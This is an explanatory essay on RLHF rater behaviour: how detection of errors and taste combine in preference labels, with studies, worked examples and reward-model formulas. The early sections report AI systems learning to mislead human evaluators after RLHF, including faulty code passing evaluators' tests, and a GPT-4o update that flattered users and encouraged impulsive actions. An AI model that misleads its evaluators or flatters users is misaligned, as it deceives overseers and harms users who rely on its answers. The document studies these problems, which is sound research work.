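If raters approve of answers whose errors they miss, training a model on their approval may make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after such training. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct. The programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

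| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models got barely more answers right, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They were still making an effort, as readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540). Those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones could pass all of the few tests an evaluator wrote.

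The study is much weaker evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

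Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the middle row of the table with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original human evaluations still show that evaluators can get worse at spotting errors without putting in less effort. But the rerun suggests that a model with enough information may learn to be correct instead of merely persuasive.

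*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received a perfect satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but misleading language became more common. On questions about politics, for example, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8%.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update in late April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One of several training changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

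Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the model based on the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

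The A/B test measured preference, but OpenAI had no test of whether users noticed the flattery. The positive result could have come from users who missed it or from users who noticed and enjoyed it. The expert testers could tell the new model from the old one but couldn't say how they differed. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

Experiments confirm that people often rate sycophantic answers highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two studies with 1,604 people in total. Some participants read advice about an invented conflict, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both studies, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. These responses also made them more convinced that they were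 in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues note that this kind of sycophancy is hard to recognize in a single answer, because personal questions have no answer key.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. When a simulated user pushed back on factual questions, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark, so participants may have seen few factual errors in their own conversations. They may have been reacting to a difference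 in manner that they could see.

People don't always favor flattery, either. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary and sycophantic versions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose sycophantic answers only about half the time, while AI judges chose them about 75–85% of the time. As with the poems, an even split doesn't show whether people missed the flattery or disagreed about it.

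### Asking for a preference and for the flaw

A developer can separate these explanations by asking the same raters two questions about pairs in which one answer has a planted error. The raters first say which answer they prefer, as in ordinary labeling. On the next screen, they mark the sentence they think is wrong or say that they see no error.

Raters must state their preference before they look for errors, because looking may change it. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores were more closely related to errors when raters checked for errors before scoring. Raters should also have to locate the error, since people may call an answer inaccurate just because they dislike it. In the same study, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in answers to the wrong request, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

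Suppose 200 raters compare the two summaries of the bridge article and give these answers:

| | Prefer the accurate, cautious summary | Prefer the wrong, confident summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the error | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Missed the error | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| All | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The preference labels alone show that 62% of raters prefer the inaccurate summary. But 80% of the raters who found the error prefer the accurate summary, and 80% of those who missed it prefer the inaccurate one.

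The earlier mixture formula would fail badly here because it assumes that raters who miss the difference guess. These raters missed the error but could still choose by tone. If a share m of them prefer the accurate summary, the formula becomes

P(accurate) = qθ + (1 − q)m

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A developer who knew that q was 0.3 but assumed that m was one half would calculate a θ of 0.1 and conclude that 90% of raters who notice the error prefer the wrong summary, when only 20% do.

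The developer can test whether tone explains the choices of the 140 raters who missed the error by correcting the mistake in the confident summary and giving this control pair to another 200 raters. If 80% of them choose the confident summary, the raters who missed the error chose as they would have without it. The control pair also shows how often raters mark the sentence about the closure by chance. If only 4 of the 200 mark it when it is correct, few of the 60 raters who found the error were guessing.

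The 12 raters who found the error and still chose the wrong summary may think that readability matters more than a three-week difference, which is a real preference. Or they may have noticed the error only when the second question prompted them to search. To tell which, the developer can ask for their preference again at the end. If most of them switch, they had probably missed the error when they first chose.

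Marks need careful scoring because people often disagree about where an error is. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the overlap between two people's marks on the same texts was at most about 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.20 if they also had to agree on the type of error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) also found the task hard for people, and the quality of crowdworkers' marks varied even after a qualification test. Even with a planted error, the developer should decide in advance which marks to accept.

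### Do critiques and tools solve the problem?

An obvious remedy for missed errors is to help raters look for them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested several aids on people checking sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output, and the study focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence.

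Showing raters search results and quoted evidence worked best. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" had no significant effect on accuracy.

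These results also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, made raters less accurate.

Stronger models don't necessarily make better aids. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but a non-significant 5.3 points where they were wrong. Dividing questions into smaller tasks helped with some kinds of question but not with detecting deception, where a missed flaw could matter most.

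AI assistance can still be worthwhile if it is usually right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped more than its bad advice hurt. But people may check less carefully when an AI has already done the work. Annotators in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) showed a weak tendency to save effort by reporting too few errors in AI-generated labels. Those with more negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate overall.

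These four studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether an aid also changes what raters prefer. The most direct evidence comes from AI judges. When Findeis and colleagues gave a simple GPT-4o judge a fact-checking tool, it chose the answer without planted errors 81% of the time, up from 63%. A more detailed prompt raised the figure to 78% without any tool. On hard programming problems, judges without tools chose the correct program only 26–42% of the time, possibly because they favored the style of the faulty programs, which GPT-4 had written. Running the code raised this to about 71% for one of the weakest judges and 72% for one of the strongest. Tools gave mixed results in mathematics, and human raters may not respond to tools as AI judges do.

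The table from the bridge example can show whether a critique only helps human raters see the error or also changes how they choose. Suppose a critique doubles the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.6. If it changes nothing else, the share of raters who prefer the accurate summary should rise from 38% to 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If the share rises to 70% instead, the critique has also changed how raters choose. They may be giving accuracy more weight or simply following the critique.

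To find out whether raters check a critique or just trust it, the developer can show them the corrected pair with a critique that falsely claims the confident summary is wrong. Without a critique, 80% chose that summary. If only 50% choose it with the false critique, many raters are trusting the critique without checking it, and some of the apparent improvement on the original pair probably came from the same habit.

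## How training raters changes each component

A developer can train its raters before they start labeling, then check whether the training worked by seeing if the raters agree with each other more often. But agreement can rise either because raters notice more or because their tastes have become more alike.

Inter-rater agreement, A, is how often two different raters give the same answer to the same pair. Suppose each rater independently detects the rhyme in the goldfish poems with probability q. Both detect it with probability q², and they then agree if both like couplets (θ²) or both like irregular rhyme ((1 − θ)²). In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, so their answers match half the time:

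A = q²[θ² + (1 − θ)²] + (1 − q²)/2 = ½(1 + q²(2θ − 1)²)

| Detection rate q | Taste share θ | Agreement A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 58.0% |

If everyone who hears the rhyme likes couplets, raising the share of raters who hear it (q) from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts agreement from 62.5% to 90.5%. If only 60% of those who hear it like couplets (θ = 0.6), the same increase in q lifts agreement by about one point, and a developer might conclude that the training had failed. Training that left q at 0.5 but raised θ from 0.6 to 0.9 would look more successful, because agreement would rise from 50.5% to 58%.

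For a single pair, agreement between raters provides no information beyond the vote count. If 60% of raters choose the poem in couplets, two raters will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whatever combination of q and θ produced the 60%.

### Combining agreement with retests

Retest agreement, R, supplies the missing information. If detection varies from trial to trial, R = ½(1 + q²), as in the discussion of repeated questions. Missed differences lower both R and A, but differences in taste between raters lower only A. Dividing one by the other therefore removes q:

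(2A − 1) / (2R − 1) = (2θ − 1)²

Here are two courses that raise agreement by the same amount:

| | A | R | q | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 62.5% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| After a course that sharpens perception | 61.5% | 82.0% | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| After a course that changes taste | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.5 | 0.98 |

For the course that sharpens perception, 2A − 1 is 0.23 and 2R − 1 is 0.64. Their ratio is 0.36, and its square root is 0.6, which gives a θ of 0.8. A θ of 0.2 would give the same ratio, so the developer has to check the vote count to see which poem is ahead.

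Retests can also require fewer judgments. If all judgments were independent, a developer would need two raters to judge about 770 comparisons before training and about 770 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point rise in agreement. About 80 repeats at each stage would be enough to detect the rise in R from 62.5% to 82%.

If detection is a fixed trait of each rater, 2R − 1 equals q instead of q², and the developer should divide by (2R − 1)². The figures from before training would then put (2θ − 1)² at 0.09/0.0625 = 1.44. Its maximum is 1, so those figures would rule out the trait version if they came from a large enough sample. When q and θ vary between pairs, the first formula gives an average that gives more weight to pairs with easily noticed differences.

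Memory is one of several things that can make these formulas inaccurate. Suppose q is 0.5, all detectors share a taste, and raters copy their earlier answer from memory on 20% of repeats. R rises from 62.5% to 70% while A stays the same. The formulas then give a q of 0.63 and a θ of 0.90, wrongly suggesting that the detectors' tastes are divided.

Shared habits have the opposite effect. If nobody hears the rhyme but everyone picks the longer poem 80% of the time, A and R are both 68%. The formulas give a q of 0.6 and a unanimous taste, but these describe length rather than rhyme. The developer can detect the habit by making the couplet poem longer in half the pairs. Raters would still agree 68% of the time but would choose couplets only half the time.

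Indifference is harder to spot. Suppose every rater hears the rhyme, but half don't care about it and choose at random, so R is 75%. If all raters then follow a guideline to prefer regular rhyme, R rises to 100% and q, as calculated by the trait formula, rises from 0.5 to 1, even though their ability to hear the rhyme hasn't changed.

The format of the question also affects how much raters agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Agreement was still higher for the comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. A developer that switched from ratings to comparisons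 while training its raters could therefore mistake the effect of the new format for an effect of the training.

### A before-and-after test

To find out what a course changes, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare two equally difficult sets of material. Each set should include ordinary preference pairs and discrimination tests with known answers. Some of the tests should cover differences that the course teaches, and others should cover differences it doesn't mention.
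2. Give half the raters one set and half the other. Repeat some of the preference pairs with the positions swapped and at least 20 items in between.
3. Randomly assign half the raters to the course. Give the rest the same amount of practice without it.
4. Test everyone on the set they haven't seen, including those who did badly in the course.
5. Compare the changes in discrimination scores, R, A and θ between the two groups.

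The practice group is necessary because people improve merely by getting used to a test. Ares and Varela conclude that trained assessors' advantage over consumers comes mainly from being familiar with the procedures and better able to describe what they perceive. They also cite studies in which discrimination and consensus improved most in the first few training sessions. Without a practice group, a developer might credit those early gains to the content of the course.

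The tests on differences that raters weren't trained to spot show how far the training carries over. Trained assessors outperform consumers mainly on products they have trained on, so a rater who has practiced finding wrong dates may be no better at noticing a missing explanation.

Retesting all the raters after the course separates the effect of training from the effect of selection. Suppose 40 of 100 raters have a q of 0.9 and the other 60 have a q of 0.2, for an average of 0.48. If the developer drops the 60 after the course, the average rises to 0.9 even if nobody learned anything. The developer can measure the effect of selection by recalculating the "before" results for only the raters it kept. Sensory panels usually involve both selection and training, since companies choose assessors for their acuity and then train them.

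### Trained listeners and loudspeakers

Sean Olive's *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003) compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers and college students. Over 18 months, 36 groups of listeners tested four loudspeakers.

In *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (Olive, 2008), listeners rated each loudspeaker on an 11-point preference scale, using four pieces of music. The tests were double-blind, and a machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position before it played.

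Trained and untrained listeners ranked the four loudspeakers in essentially the same order, although trained listeners gave lower ratings. Two groups ranking four loudspeakers at random would produce the same order one time in 24. The highest-rated loudspeakers had the flattest frequency response, so they reproduced low, middle and high sounds most evenly. An earlier conference version of *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners*, with 199 listeners, found similar preferences.

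The groups differed much more in a performance score called the F statistic. Trained listeners' average scores were 3 to 27 times as high as those of the other groups. Olive (2008), in *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners*, gives each group's score as a percentage of the trained listeners' score:

| Group | F relative to trained listeners |
|---|---|
| Audio retailers | 35% |
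| Audio reviewers | 20% |
| Marketing and sales staff | 10% |
| College students | 4% |

In its simplest form, a listener's F is

F = n × (variance of the loudspeakers' average ratings) / (variance of repeated ratings of the same loudspeaker)

where n is the number of times the listener rated each loudspeaker. Suppose three listeners rate four loudspeakers four times each:

| Listener | Average ratings | Typical variation in repeated ratings (standard deviation) | F |
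|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Ben | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 26.7 |
| Chloe | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 26.7 |

Ben and Chloe both score four times as high as Ana, Ben because he reports larger differences in liking and Chloe because her repeated ratings are more consistent. A listener who heard every difference but liked all four loudspeakers equally would get an F of about 1, the same as someone who heard no difference.

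F therefore mixes discrimination with strength of preference and consistency. The students' low F scores may not be due to poor hearing. They gave all four loudspeakers very similar and very high ratings, which Olive takes as a sign that they were easily satisfied. An ABX test could have shown whether they heard the differences. F also depends on which products are compared. In a test with only three of the four loudspeakers, listeners' F scores were about seven times higher on average.

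The study also does not show how much of the trained listeners' advantage came from training. Olive (2009) describes software that the audio company Harman uses both to train listeners and to select them. Its 17 tasks give constant feedback and get harder as the listener improves. In one, the listener compares a piece of music with a version that has certain frequencies boosted or cut, and says which band has changed. Harman uses the scores to pick the most discriminating and reliable listeners, so the 12 in the 2003 study may have had better hearing or more motivation than average before training. Professional experience alone was not enough for a high score in that study, as the reviewers did worse than the retailers.

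The course probably didn't change the listeners' taste much, because people who had not taken it favored the same loudspeakers. Constantly comparing altered music with a "flat" original could have taught the listeners to regard any departure from flat as a fault. Similar group averages can still hide individual differences, and the published summary doesn't include the share of each group that preferred one loudspeaker to another.

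### When experts like different things

In wine tasting, expertise is associated with different preferences. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings, in which 506 people tried a selection from 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew the price. Tasters rated each wine as bad, okay, good or great. About 12% had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

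When one wine costs ten times as much as another, the study's model predicts that non-experts will rate it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale and experts about 7 points higher. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the positive effect among experts is significant only at the 10% level. Price and training together explain only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

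Weaker perception alone can't explain the gap. If non-experts had the same preferences as experts but perceived every quality of the wine less clearly, their ratings would be less closely related to price, but the relationship would not reverse. The groups may have different preferences, or they may notice different qualities, as with the raters who preferred a confident summary because they missed its error. For example, both groups might dislike the bitterness of some expensive wines, while only the experts notice a complexity that non-experts would also enjoy if they could taste it.

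Goldstein and colleagues ask whether experts acquire their taste or whether people with a certain innate ability are more likely to take wine courses. Answering this would take repeated blind tastings by the same people before and after a course, with a comparison group that didn't take it. A single comparison of experts with non-experts can't distinguish the two explanations.

They also describe triangle tests by Weil, in which tasters compared a producer's ordinary wine with its reserve wine, which cost about ten times as much. Only 40% picked the odd glass, and half of those preferred the reserve. This even split is weak evidence that people who can tell the wines apart disagree about which is better, because most of the correct answers were probably guesses. By the guessing correction, 40 correct answers from 100 tasters would come from about 10 detectors and 30 lucky guessers. Even if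 all 10 detectors preferred the reserve, only about 25 of the 40 would choose it, assuming the guessers split evenly.

Sensory scientists generally avoid the problem by not using trained panels to test liking. *Recommendations for Publications Containing Sensory Data* (Society of Sensory Professionals, 2018) also states this rule. Harman does use trained listeners to judge preference, and Olive's results are the justification for that exception. A developer that wants to do the same with text would need its own evidence that trained and untrained raters like the same answers.

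### Writers and general readers

Two studies of AI-written fiction suggest that trained writers and general readers often prefer different texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers, mostly from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, and three AI models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI one, without knowing which was which, based on either overall quality or closeness to the original author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

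Some of the AI excerpts came from models that received the same instructions and 20 sample passages as the writers. The others came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on one author's complete works.

| Question | AI method | MFA readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | MFA agreement (κ) | General agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompting | 27% | 57% | 77% (0.41) | 55% (0.08) |
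| Quality | Fine-tuning | 58% | 70% | 84% (0.67) | 63% (0.12) |
| Style | Prompting | 29% | 51% | 83% (0.58) | 55% (0.10) |
| Style | Fine-tuning | 74% | 80% | 82% (0.54) | 76% (0.26) |

The shares for prompting are converted from odds ratios, which can make preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of about 8 in favor of AI corresponds to a share of 74%, because the ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning (2.85 to 1) by the human excerpt's (1 to 2.85).

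The agreement figures (A) are calculated from Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. If a share p of choices favor AI, chance agreement C is p² + (1 − p)², and A = C + κ(1 − C). This assumes that the researchers calculated κ from whether each reader chose the AI or the human excerpt.

The MFA readers may have had sharper perception, different taste or both. They agreed 84% of the time on the quality of fine-tuned excerpts, so they clearly noticed something and valued it in much the same way. By the agreement formula, q must be at least about 0.82, and in a typical pair at least 91% of the readers who detected a difference must have preferred the same excerpt.

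The general readers' 55% agreement on the quality of prompted excerpts fits a q of 0.32 with a shared taste, but it also fits readers who noticed everything and typically split 66 to 34. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because general readers have diverse tastes. Careless reading could also produce it. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need three or four minutes to read two 450-word excerpts. They also required written reasons and screened them for signs of careless or AI-written answers. Showing some readers the same pair twice would have helped to separate diverse tastes from careless reading.

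But general readers were not simply guessing. On style, they chose the fine-tuned excerpts 80% of the time, which requires a q of at least 0.6. As with wine, missed differences could have moved their 57% preference for prompted AI writing closer to an even split, but could not have produced a majority opposite to the writers'. The two groups must have valued or noticed different things.

Training may change both what raters can tell apart and what they prefer. MFA readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts that an AI detector scored as more AI-like, while general readers did not penalize them. Clichés explained about 16% of this effect among the MFA readers. General readers may have missed the clichés or not minded them, and testing whether they can tell clichéd excerpts from others would show which. After fine-tuning removed many of the AI-like features, the two groups' preferences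 moved closer together, although general readers still favored AI writing by a wider margin.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers explaining their choices often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while MFA students discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and specific images. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose sentences are known for their length. That reader clearly noticed the feature and disliked it. But most of the explanations show only what people chose to mention, and MFA students have more practice describing prose.

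This second study used 131 general readers, the same 28 writers and apparently the same excerpts, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports majority votes, which widen the gap. The writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of prompted pairs by majority vote, compared with about 73% of individual choices.

Neither study shows what MFA training does. The programs admit people who already write well and who may have had unusual tastes before they enrolled. The writers had also practiced the imitation task and earned $75 to $100 for every ten comparisons, while Chakrabarty and colleagues paid general readers about $15 an hour. Any of these differences could have made the writers more attentive. Some writers also doubted their own standards afterwards. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, one writer said they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text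 over the more distinctive one.

### Selecting raters who agree with researchers

AI developers have long selected raters by comparing their answers with the developers' own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates ranked several model outputs, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of its researchers, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. OpenAI also tested whether candidates could identify sensitive content and write good responses to sensitive requests.

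Suppose the researcher always detects the difference between two answers. Let q be the probability that a rater detects it, and φ the probability that a rater who detects it prefers the same answer as the researcher. The rater then matches the researcher with probability qφ + (1 − q)/2. A 75% match could come from a rater who detects half the differences and always agrees with the researcher on those, or from one who detects every difference and agrees on three quarters of them.

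This kind of screening can therefore select for taste unintentionally. Suppose all the raters in a pool have a q of 0.8, but half like couplets and half like irregular rhyme. If the researcher likes couplets, raters who share that taste match the researcher 90% of the time, and the others 10%. A test of 20 pairs with a 75% cutoff then keeps almost everyone who likes couplets and removes everyone else. Agreement among the raters rises from 50% to 82%, but retest agreement stays at 82% because their perception hasn't changed.

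Screening does not always raise agreement. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI hired both groups through the same vendors, but other differences between them could explain the gap.

More recent figures have the same ambiguity. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. The human figure could come from annotators who notice 40% of the differences, always agree with the experts on those, and guess on the rest, or from annotators who notice every difference but agree with the experts on only 70% of them.

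A developer can avoid the problem by using pairs with known answers, selecting raters by how often they find planted errors. The developer could then check whether raters who pass and raters who fail have similar preferences on pairs where both groups can easily see the difference. If their preferences differ, selecting for perception has also changed the mix of tastes.

### Training with written guidelines

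Guidelines can change what raters notice by listing things to check, such as whether the dates in a summary match the source. They can also specify which answer raters should choose once they notice a difference. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced training data, but OpenAI told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same labeler could therefore switch from a helpful answer to a safer one without seeing either answer differently.

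When a feature is easy to see, training can greatly increase agreement without improving raters' ability to perceive it. Suppose all raters notice which of two answers is shorter, and half prefer the shorter one. They then receive a guideline to favor brevity, and 95% follow it. Agreement between pairs of raters rises from 50% to 90.5%. If each rater applies their own rule consistently, retest agreement is 100% before and after training.

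In the formulas, θ has moved from 0.5 to 0.95, but what the raters themselves like may not have changed. The developer can check by asking them after the training which answer is better under the guidelines and which they would rather receive. If raters still split evenly on the second question, they have learned a rule without changing their taste. If they have shifted toward the shorter answer on both questions, the training may have changed what they like, although some may be saying what they think the developer wants to hear.

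## Using the two measurements in training and evaluation

A developer that knows roughly how many raters notice a difference, and which side they like, can decide what to do with the labels:

| What the tests show | What to do | How the label enters the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Few raters notice, and the difference doesn't matter | Record a tie | A formula that allows ties |
| Few raters notice, but the difference matters | Find better raters, or give raters more time or tools | Only after relabeling |
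| Most raters notice and like the same side | Use the label | The standard Bradley–Terry formula |
| Most raters notice but are divided | Keep the distribution of votes, adapt to each user, or decide openly whose taste counts | Soft labels or a distribution of rewards |
| Only certain raters notice | Give them more weight, or ask what they saw | A separate precision for each rater |

Cases where few raters detect a difference need the most care. If most raters miss the wrong closure time in the bridge summary and the developer records a tie, the reward model learns that the error doesn't matter. A tie is right only if the difference would be unimportant even to someone who knew about it.

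When a few raters disagree with the rest, asking them why can be more useful than adjusting their weight. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking for health advice, where one rater may care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to a doctor, and a third about not causing anxiety. A click doesn't record which of these mattered most. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that raters had wide latitude and frequently used it arbitrarily. A dissenter may have caught an error, had different priorities or clicked carelessly, and a sentence of explanation can help show which.

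### One 60% label, two meanings

Suppose 200 raters compare the two goldfish poems, then compare a long answer (A) and a short answer (B) to a question about buying a necklace.

| Pair | Notice and prefer A | Notice and prefer B | Miss the difference | Clicks on A if everyone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 45 | 5 | 150 | 120 |
| Necklace answers | 110 | 70 | 20 | 120 |

Both pairs produce a 60% label. For the poems, q is 0.25 and θ is 0.9, so few people notice the difference, but nearly all who notice it prefer the same poem. For the necklace answers, q is 0.9 and θ is 0.61, so nearly everyone notices the difference, but people disagree about which answer is better.

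If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the reward model treats both pairs as clear wins for A. Neither pair limits A's lead, so training keeps increasing it until other data or the training settings stop it. A soft label avoids this by setting the target to 0.6 instead of 1, so the best-fitting lead is 0.41 points for both pairs. Training on all 200 individual clicks gives the same result.

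Adding a tie option supplies new information, and two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry formula can use it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain where they come from. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges need a "threshold of sensory perception" and will declare a tie if the difference they perceive is below it. If d is A's lead and α is the threshold, then

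P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − α)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(−d − α)))

and the rest are ties. This closely resembles the 2-AC model for placebo pairs, with α in place of τ. Davidson's 1970 model instead keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins equal to e^d, however many ties there are:

P(A) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time, with ν = 1 for Davidson and α of about 1.1 for Rao–Kupper.

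If everyone who misses the difference ticks "tie", the poems get 45 votes for A, 150 ties and 5 votes for B, and the necklace answers get 110, 20 and 70. The reward models then learn these leads for A:

| Reward model | Poems | Necklace answers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label, no ties | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Davidson, ν fixed at 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rao–Kupper, α fixed at 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Davidson, ν fitted to each pair | 2.20 | 0.45 |
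| Separate precision for each rater | 2.20 | 0.45 |

A tie option alone doesn't solve the problem. With ν fixed, the Davidson model uses only A's votes minus B's votes, which is 40 for both pairs, so it gives them the same lead. Rao–Kupper gives the divided pair the larger lead because it counts the lack of ties as evidence that one answer is much better. The Davidson model can separate the pairs only if ν can vary between them. It then attributes the poems' many ties to a difference that is hard to notice, and A's lead of 2.20 for the poems is the natural logarithm of 45/5.

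Few real pairs have 200 votes, so a developer would have to estimate ν for a whole type of pair, such as poems that differ in rhyme. A discrimination test on that type of pair would help, because many people with no preference don't tick "tie".

Giving each rater their own precision produces the same leads without a tie option, if the developer knows who can hear the rhyme. The 150 raters who can't hear it get a precision of zero, so their guesses have no effect. This works only if the precision comes from a discrimination test, not from agreement with other raters as in Crowd-BT.

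*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) offers a correction for existing datasets that have no ties. It proves that forcing a choice makes the learned lead too small if the Rao–Kupper model is right and raters who would have called a tie pick at random. With the paper's preferred setting (an α of about 1.6), the correction raises the lead from 0.41 to 0.71. But it makes the same change for both pairs, because it uses only the 60%.

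### What training does with a small lead

A soft label also doesn't ensure that the finished chatbot serves both tastes. Chen and colleagues give a formula for what direct preference optimization (DPO) would do in the ideal case. If a share p of labels favor A, training multiplies the odds of the model giving A instead of B by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

where b is a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. Liu, Ge and Zhu use a b of 0.1. With a 60% label, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to give the long or the short necklace answer would give the long one 98% of the time, although 70 of the 180 people who noticed the difference prefer the short one.

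If p is one half, the factor is 1 and training doesn't change the odds, so recording a tie keeps the model as it is. When raters are divided over a pair, the developer has to do something more deliberate than record a tie, such as letting users choose the response length.

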